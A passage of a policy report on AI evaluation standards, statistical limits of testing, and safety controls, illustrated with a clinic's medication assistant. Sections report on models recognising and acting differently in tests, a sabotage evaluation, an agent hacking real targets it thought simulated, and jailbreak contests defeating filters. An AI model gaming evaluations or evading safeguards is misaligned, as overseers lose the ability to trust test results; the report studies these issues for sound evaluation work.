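The final report should claim no more than the test showed. A clinic could report, with a margin of error, that "version 3.2 of the assistant, with the clinic's own instructions and files, gave unsafe advice on about 9% of 300 questions from adult patients". It should not conclude that "the assistant is 91% safe", because future patients may ask about different drugs. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's aims and methods, while UK AISI's summary notes exceptions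 for dangerous material, successful attacks and questions that might leak into training data. The clinic could publish its method and marking scheme but keep the 300 questions private.

An auditor can check much of this from the records, including whether a dated definition existed before the run, whether any question appeared in two sets, and whether the report states how many unsafe answers the grader missed.

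### Objections to NIST's draft

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the only known comments are those that commenters released themselves, and these may not be typical. The three discussed here all praise the draft and recommend that it cover more.

NFHA and 17 other civil society groups object that the draft gives too little help with discrimination. They want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare to test for disparate treatment, where a system responds differently to identical requests from different groups, and disparate impact, where the outcomes differ. The clinic could send each question twice, changing only the patient's name, and compare the advice. The groups argue that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a perfectly run test can miss the harm that matters most. They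 also call for more than one method, which NFHA's own experience supports, since manual checks found hallucinations and faulty prompts that its automated scoring had missed. Some of their demands, such as mandatory monitoring and assessment, go further than NIST can in a voluntary document.

The Princeton researchers object that accuracy counts all failures equally. An answer in the wrong format counts the same as one that deletes a customer database. In the clinic's test, advice to take a tablet after breakfast instead of before it might count the same as advice that causes a haemorrhage. The researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. They also argue, based on more than 500 runs with 14 models, that reliability should be an objective in its own right.

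The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) focuses on people who use test results to certify or insure AI systems. The organisation has an interest in the subject because it campaigns for independent certification, but its criticism is sound. A developer comparing two drafts of a prompt can accept an ambiguous result, whereas a certifier needs a pass mark and an independent evaluator. The comment also finds no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one. The broadband company had the same problem with ISO/IEC 42001 when its supplier changed the model.

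The objection about repeat testing would be the easiest of these objections for NIST to meet. NIST could tell evaluators, in a single sentence, to state which changes to the model, instructions or files would make their results out of date.

### What the network left out

The International Network's document excludes red teaming, tests of agents, studies of what models tend to do (their propensities), and studies of how much a model helps its users. It also excludes assessments by specialists and open-ended tests in the real world. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first. That is a reasonable place to begin, but most of the evidence about the most severe risks comes from the excluded methods.

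The attack on the hospital's computers shows why several kinds of test are needed. A coding benchmark might reveal that a model can write file-locking software. Learning whether criminals could get that software from the public version requires red teaming, in which testers attack the model's safeguards. Agent tests examine whether the model could carry out the whole attack. Propensity tests examine whether it might do so without being told to, and the simulations with Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model's own answers are poor evidence of this.

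Human uplift studies randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so they come closer than any benchmark to measuring how much a model changes attackers' chance of success. Bean's experiment used the same design to test medical help and found that people got almost no benefit from models that did very well on their own.

Randomised controlled trials of AI are difficult to run, and the methods are still developing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage. For example, a model may change or disappear before a trial ends. Practitioners have begun to use solutions such as shared task libraries and test systems with fixed versions. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose a basis for standardising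 the trials. They take four kinds of validity from the social sciences and add a principle on transparency and repeatability.

NIST has also started on this subject. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI", or super intelligence, is the new federal name for AI.) The International Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next documents. Tests of agents have caused incidents, so a standard must also cover the safety of testing.

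### The documents in preparation

Several other bodies are writing documents on testing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 on 20 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2026). It covers systems that turn text prompts into text, and it will draw on ISO/IEC 42119-7, the red-teaming part of the same series. By June, ISO had listed it as an approved project with a working draft.

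TS 42119-8 is the most relevant of these for the clinic, because it covers whole systems and would contain requirements. But the proposal rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. A fixed minimum would be arbitrary, since a clinic needs a more precise result than a firm testing a recipe app, but without any rule a firm could test 40 prompts and claim conformity. The standard could instead require each firm to calculate the number of prompts from the highest failure rate it will accept and to show the calculation.

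NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a general draft framework, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Corporate Compliance Insights describes its four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The clinic could combine a benchmark, a red-teaming session and a supervised trial with nurses in one assessment. However, because each organisation designs its own assessment, a buyer couldn't easily compare the results for two products.

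NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, AITE, has nearly the opposite strengths. As PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains, NIST scores all models the same way and tests them on data their developers have never seen, which is a good defence against contamination. Outside experts may contribute data and receive a comparison of leading models in return, so a group of hospitals might one day submit questions about medicines. For now, AITE concentrates on models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST cautions that results on so few tasks do not predict performance in every real application.

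Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice is the only one of these texts that already creates commitments. Developers who sign the chapter agree that their evaluations will have internal validity (the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can obtain the same result). They also agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and in most cases to use independent outside evaluators.

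| Document | Scope | Obligations | Status | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | None; voluntary | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | Use in certification; when to test again |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | Automated tests with existing benchmarks | None; recommendations | Complete since July 2026 | Red teaming, agents, propensities and uplift; writing new tests; interpreting results |
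| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming of AI systems | Voluntary | In development | Failure rates in ordinary use, which need other methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality and safety of text-to-text systems | Requirements for firms that claim conformity | Working draft in June 2026 | Numerical minimums; attacks that don't use prompts |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Custom assessments of any AI system | None; voluntary | Draft; comments closed in October 2026 | A common test that would make products comparable |
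| NIST AITE | Scores on hidden data | None; developers volunteer | First phase began in summer 2026 | Purely text-based tasks, at first |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Evaluations of the most advanced models for systemic risk | Commitments by developers who sign | Final since July 2025 | Ordinary products and errors |

The strictest rules on testing therefore apply to a handful of developers and a few extreme risks. The firm that sells the clinic its assistant can choose among several sets of good advice, but it does not have to follow any of them unless its contract with the clinic requires the test.

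## What test results can prove

The clinic's evaluator estimated that the medication assistant gave unsafe advice on about 9% of 300 questions. Another 300 questions from the same patients would have produced a slightly different figure, and the clinic needs to know how much the figure could vary before relying on it. Some harms that worry regulators are far rarer, and a test of 300 questions might not produce any of them.

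### Sampling error

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 200 independent questions. The standard error, which measures how far such a percentage typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 5.5 points here, so it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. To halve the width they would need 800 questions.

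If a second model answers a different 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this error, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

Finding no clear difference between two models in a test does not prove that they are equal. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers and found no strong evidence that four others, including the small Haiku 4.5, differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. To conclude that the small model is just as good, a buyer needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

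For the clinic's 28 unsafe answers out of 300, the formula gives a margin of 3.3 points. But 12 of the 28 are an estimate. The pharmacists found four unsafe answers among the 92 in their sample that the grader had passed, and the evaluator scaled this up to all 300. That uncertainty widens the margin to about 4.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 14%. Even the lower figure is above the clinic's limit of 2%, so the clinic keeps the nurse.

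A result of 3% would have been harder to use, because its interval would run from about 1% to 5% even with a perfect grader. A standard could settle such cases in advance by requiring the upper end of the interval, rather than the estimate, to be below the limit. A firm with an uncertain result would then have to test more or keep its safeguard.

Adding questions to a test does not remove errors that come from the grader. If a grading model favours one assistant's style, a longer test only measures that bias more precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that only adding graders helps. It also notes that evaluators who run each question once cannot separate random variation between runs from other sources of error.

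### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A score of 80% can describe a model's performance on a fixed set of questions or on all potential questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

Suppose a model gets the same 160 of 200 questions right every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 5.5 points, because another 200 questions might have been harder.

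Most models also vary in their answers to the same question. With n questions and k runs of each, let B be the variance between questions and W the variance between runs of one question. The standard errors are then

benchmark accuracy: √(W / kn)

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n).

If B and W each make up half of the total variance at 80% accuracy, both are 0.08, and 200 questions give these 95% margins:

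| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 3.9 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 10 | ± 1.2 points | ± 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | None | ± 3.9 points |

Repeating the questions can therefore remove all the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark but only some of the uncertainty about accuracy on similar questions. A developer checking whether an update has broken anything can use benchmark accuracy. The clinic needs generalized accuracy because next month's patients will ask new questions.

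The same issue arises with graders. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the reliability of a panel of three grading models rose from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, when the analysis treated the panel as fixed rather than as a sample of possible graders. The higher figure is valid only for claims about how that particular panel judges.

### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Its basic form is

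ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b.

Here p is the probability that a language model answers a question correctly, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The term a is the language model's ability, and b is the question's effect, which is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The method treats b as random, which means treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. Evaluators usually assume that these effects follow a bell curve and estimate its spread from the results.

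Suppose one language model has an ability of 1.39 and a stronger one has 2.39:

| Ability | Hard question (b = −2) | Average question (b = 0) | Easy question (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 35% | 80% | 97% |
| 2.39 | 60% | 92% | 99% |

The same gain in ability adds about 24 percentage points on the hard question and two on the easy one. To find generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the bell curve of question effects. If the question effects have a standard deviation of 2, the weaker model's generalized accuracy is about 70%, although its chance of answering an average question correctly is 80%.

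Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates stayed close to the simple averages, but the intervals changed. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the usual formula's intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, they were valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

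The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, and a narrow interval from a badly specified statistical model would be misleading. The method provides some ways to check these assumptions and can also identify odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

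The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent across runs of the same question but varied more between questions. This matters to a firm trying to fix faults, because a question that a model gets wrong every time is much easier to investigate than one it gets wrong occasionally.

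Statistical methods cannot determine which questions count as similar to those in the benchmark. A precise score also does not help if the test lacks construct validity or the answers leaked into the training data.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose the assistant has a repaired version that gives no unsafe answers in 300 independent questions. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so rates above 1% are hard to reconcile with the test. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

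3 / n,

because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A firm that tests 40 prompts without a failure has shown only that the rate is probably below 7.5%. To meet its limit of 2%, the clinic needs at least 150 questions without a failure.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4.7 million trials in total. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since a service with ten million conversations a day would still have about ten failures a day.

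A computer can run three million prompts, but checking the answers is harder. The clinic's grader caught only six of the ten unsafe answers in the pharmacists' sample. If a grader caught only 60% of failures, the firm would need about five million trials instead of three million. If it also wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, people would have to read about 5,000 false alarms.

Engineers often avoid running so many trials by testing safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, provided the two fail independently. In that case, 3,000 clean trials of each part might be enough. But if both have trouble with the same misspelled drug name, the filter will miss the dangerous answers that the misspelling causes, and the combined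 rate will be higher.

Independence also matters within a single test. Suppose the 300 questions are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the correlation between results for wordings of the same question is 0.5. The test is then about as informative as 55 independent questions (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If the model has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 5.5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent questions.

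The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests for sabotage show how little can be proved by finding none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. Even if the 297 scenarios used were a random sample of real research tasks, one run of each without sabotage would rule out only sabotage rates above about 1%. The scenarios were not a random sample, and AISI advises caution because the tests covered a limited range of misaligned behaviour.

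### Why attackers break the inference

The 3/n bound applies only to questions that come from the same source as those in the test. The average failure rate on ordinary questions doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. If one prompt in 10,000 defeats a model's safeguards, an attacker who tries 10,000 prompts at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer.

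Three million harmless conversations provide almost no evidence about whether a model can withstand a determined attacker, and neither do three million known attacks if the attacker invents a new one. An evaluator can report how much effort failed to break the system, for example that four experienced testers with full access to the public version found no way past the filter in 200 hours. That is useful evidence about attackers with similar skills and time, but converting it into a probability of a successful attack requires guessing how many attackers there are and how they compare with the testers.

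### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps to process a repeat prescription and gets each step right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

or 74% of the time. To complete 97% of tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or one misread drug name may spoil every later step. A firm therefore has to test whole tasks as well as steps.

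*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on much simpler problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 right.

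The stricter measure magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be correct. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs, there is only a one-in-three chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct.

If the top five models' errors had been independent, their average would have been about 60%, not 86%. Their failures clustered on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, mostly failed the same prompts every time. Yet failing one prompt in a family only weakly predicted whether a model would fail the others. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. So even for a strong model, passing one version of a question is weak evidence that it will pass a slightly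 altered version.

The 86% should not be used as an estimate of everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Their human comparison was also imperfect, since people answered 91% of the original prompts correctly on one attempt. Results also depended on settings. When Gemini 4 Carbon did less reasoning before answering, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A buyer would therefore learn little from a score reported without the reasoning setting.

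Agents can be inconsistent in more ways, because they also choose actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 12 measures, grouped under four headings borrowed from safety-critical engineering. They used the 165 general research tasks in the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding τ-bench tasks with known errors. They ran every task five times.

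| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes were often inconsistent; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Performance after rewording, tool failures and changes in data format | Most agents coped with technical faults, but rewording still caused many to fail |
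| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more accurate; the ability to tell successes from failures improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks set rules, and how severe the consequences are | Newer models broke fewer rules; incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach |

One measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. A firm can avoid giving an agent tasks it always fails, but random failures could affect any customer.

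Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They also exclude deliberate attacks.

Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in ability produced only small gains in reliability. The evidence shows that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but it is weaker on the size of the gap. With 26 tasks, a score of 80% from one run has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the researchers used only one agent design for each benchmark. Newer models may also have improved faster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. Those scores are for single questions, so the same improvement may not carry over to long tasks with tools.

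### Behaviour in tests and in use

A precise result can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked them which were tests. Success was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Earlier, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that the internal signs of this ability grew steadily with size across 15 open models.

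These results show that models can distinguish tests from real use, but not that they do so unprompted or act on the distinction. Their judgements can also depend on clues unrelated to testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge records of real use, the identity of the model that had produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Realistic tests can be harder to recognise. In AISI's sabotage study, the four models could not reliably distinguish the simulated lab from real deployment.

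Evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed:

| Work | Result |
|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* | Changing internal signals linked to test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, in different ways in different models |
| Goodfire and UK AISI, as described in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* | Newer open models more often mention that they may be in a test, which makes them look safer than they are |
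| Knecht and colleagues, as described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) | Adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models |

The last result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because a model may still recognise a test after its remark about the test is deleted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers examined it with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. They report cases in the Transformer Circuits Thread where the model appeared to recognise an evaluation without mentioning it.

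The effect on a safety claim could be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test questions and always behaves safely when it does. If it passes 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 of them provide information about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. Nobody knows the percentage for a real model, so an evaluator can't simply correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

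A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, because it may treat the consequences as unreal. A test can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it. Claude Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real. When the incident became public in August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed this.

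### What a standard should require in reports

A standard can't make a small test prove more, but it can require evaluators to report enough for a reader to see what the test proves. Each of these items is something an auditor could check against the records:

| Item | What the standard should require | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | An interval, how the evaluator calculated it, and whether it concerns the test questions or similar ones | About 9% unsafe; 95% interval of 5% to 14% for similar questions, including grader error |
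| Number of trials | Separate counts of questions, wordings and runs, with the variation between runs | 300 questions, each in one wording and run once; variation between runs unknown |
| Conditions | The version, settings, tools, filters and source of the questions, with any signs that the model recognised the test | Version 3.2 at the settings patients use, with the clinic's files; questions from adults' telephone calls; no check for test recognition |
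| Unsupported claims | The conclusions a reader might draw that the test doesn't justify | No evidence about children, deliberate attacks or long conversations |

A report should count questions and runs separately, so that a firm can't present ten runs of 30 questions as 300 independent trials. If a test finds no failures, the report should still give an upper bound on the failure rate, so that "no unsafe answers in 40 prompts" appears next to "the rate could be as high as 7%". If the claim is about attackers, the report should give the testers' skills, access and hours instead of a failure rate.

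Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a measure of test awareness alongside their results. A standard could reasonably recommend this now, but it is too early to require a particular score because the choice of transcripts and questions can change how models rank. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* adds that a claim should state whether a person will check the output. An assistant that is right 90% of the time may be useful to a nurse who checks every answer but unacceptable if nobody checks them.

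The item on unsupported claims is the easiest to satisfy with empty words. A firm could attach the same disclaimers to every report, as many already do to their products. To prevent this, a standard could make the firm list each use it advertises and the test result that supports it. If the software firm's brochure promised safe advice for the whole family, the list would show no test result for children.

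## Controls, monitoring and changes after release

The software firm behind the clinic's medication assistant now knows how often its product gives unsafe advice. It could stop the assistant from discussing drug combinations, add a filter that catches dangerous ones, or print a warning under every answer. As with the kettle, Guide 51 puts designing out the hazard first, protecting people from it second, and warnings last. Lawyers have filed citations invented by chatbots in court, even though chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes.

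### The order of controls

Ziosi and colleagues arrange the controls for advanced AI in an order that loosely matches Guide 51's, starting with the training data and ending with measures that other people take. The last column of the table matters more than the exact ranking.

| Control | Closest step in Guide 51 | How to measure its effect | Can someone who downloads the weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
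| Training data | Safe design | Train with and without the material and compare the models' skills | Only by training on the missing material |
| Training of the model | Between design and protection | Count harmful answers, then the training needed to undo the control | Usually, and often cheaply |
| Filters and access limits | Protection | Count attacks stopped and harmless requests blocked | Yes, by not using them |
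| Measures in society | Protection and information | Time how fast people repair weaknesses | No |

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how well this protection holds up when someone fine-tunes the model to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best controls added after initial training. Good data for such an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would stop an amateur but not a government. According to Ziosi and colleagues, filtering can robustly keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but simple tendencies such as toxic language are harder to remove this way.

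Training the model to refuse is cheaper and more common. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public contest in 2025 in which contestants attacked models from seven developers about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or roughly once in 30 attempts. Developers can also try to make a finished model forget a subject, but fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests suppressing knowledge during the initial training instead. The method alternates normal training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model had only a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading models, and medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects.

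Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attacks on a model. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of harmless requests that were blocked rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took almost a quarter more computation. In a public contest soon afterwards, four people still got past the filters on all eight test questions.

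Limiting access to a model can give others time to prepare. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also began an initiative, which Epoch AI puts at more than $100 million, to secure critical software. The number of serious flaws defenders repaired before attackers had a similar tool would be a better measure than the dollar figure, which reflects only effort. Defenders did not have long. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and about a month later Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten.

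On these figures, a filter on a hosted model can achieve far more than a change to its training data. The order in Guide 51, which seems to contradict this, mainly reflects how long a control is likely to last. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a standard could reasonably let the developer rely mainly on a well-tested filter. If the developer publishes the weights, the filter gives no protection against people who run the model without it.

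### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software and allowed three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

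| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The cuts took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. A determined attacker could make up much of that by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fourth attempt would bring the released model to about 89%. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true gain would probably be smaller.)

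The modest effect is not very surprising. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming, an ability Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That second argument relies on a baseline that rises with every release, and an outside test has since weakened it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on three simulated company networks. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten,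 according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is far too small to rank the two. Neither model completed the hardest network, but K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

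Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, and a standard should require the same of any developer that claims to have made a model safer by removing data. But the decision to release should depend on the 81%, because that figure reflects what the downloadable model can do. A developer that plans to publish weights should also repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on the kind of material it removed. Training a second very large model for comparison would be expensive, so a standard could allow the comparison to be made on a smaller model, as long as the developer also tests the large one as released.

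### Verifying that a control works

A list of controls shows what a company has put in place, but not how well it works. The draft European standard, prEN 18228, has clauses on verifying controls and judging the risk that remains. CEN-CENELEC defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, so its value depends on how the requirements are written. A screenshot of the settings is enough to verify that a tutoring assistant "shall have a filter for messages about abuse", but if the filter has to catch at least 95% of such messages, the company must test it. ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to verify both that a control is in place and that it is effective.

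The tutoring company believed that its detection program caught 96% of serious conversations, which would leave 0.8 badly handled ones a year, within its limit of one. If the 96% came from a test in which the program caught 192 of 200 messages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. That would leave between 0.4 and 1.5 badly handled conversations a year, so the company could be over its limit.

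The program also only sends an alert, so school staff have to act on it. If they respond in time to nine alerts out of ten, the whole control works in 0.96 × 0.9, or about 86%, of cases, and 2.7 badly handled conversations remain. Ziosi and colleagues say that monitoring in general reduces risk only if somebody reliably acts on the signal.

A filter that is too strict could also block a pupil's question about a poem on death, and after a few such refusals the pupil may stop asking for help. A verifiable requirement could therefore read as follows. For each control on which a provider relies to keep a risk acceptable, the provider shall:

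- record which risk the control should reduce, and the limit for that risk;
- measure the risk with and without the control, at the settings that users get, including any human response;
- test the control against people trying to defeat it, if anyone has a reason to, and record their skill, access and time;
- record any new risk that the control creates, including harmless requests it blocks;
- compare the upper estimate of the residual risk with the limit;
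- state which changes to the system would make these results out of date.

The provider would then have to consider the remaining risks together, because risks that are each within their own limit could still add up to too much harm.

### Why one assessment is not enough

Hosted models change while people use them. About a month after Mythos Preview appeared, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier one. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second cyber range in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

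A model's abilities can change a lot even when its version number changes only slightly. In a July 2026 test by NIST, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. Anyone who used that result to judge K3.1 Pro in October would have been badly wrong.

Firms that use a model also change its instructions, connect new tools and fine-tune it. A broadband company's assistant, for example, poses different risks once it can issue refunds as well as explain them, even if the model stays the same.

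### One update, step by step

The broadband company has been waiting to learn who should test again when its supplier replaces the model. Suppose the supplier announces that a new version will take over in four weeks. The work could be divided like this:

| Test | Who repeats it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse | Supplier | The new model may be able to do more, and customers cannot easily test this |
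| 500 questions about bills, faults and refunds | Company | Only the company knows the right answers |
| Passing questions about medical alarms to a person | Company | This works only if the model follows the instruction |
| Filter for invented refund rules | Company | The company adjusted it to the old model's mistakes |
| Hidden instructions in customers' messages | Both | The supplier tests the model, and the company tests it with its own tools |
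| Staff can take over within a minute | Nobody | This depends on the chat software, which has not changed |

The company gives the 500 questions to both versions, and each gets three wrong, well within the 2% limit. The old model misquotes router prices in all three. The new one makes one mistake about a bill and answers two questions about medical alarms itself, telling both customers to leave the router unplugged overnight. A manager who looked only at the score would approve the update, so the company has to compare the individual answers as well as the totals.

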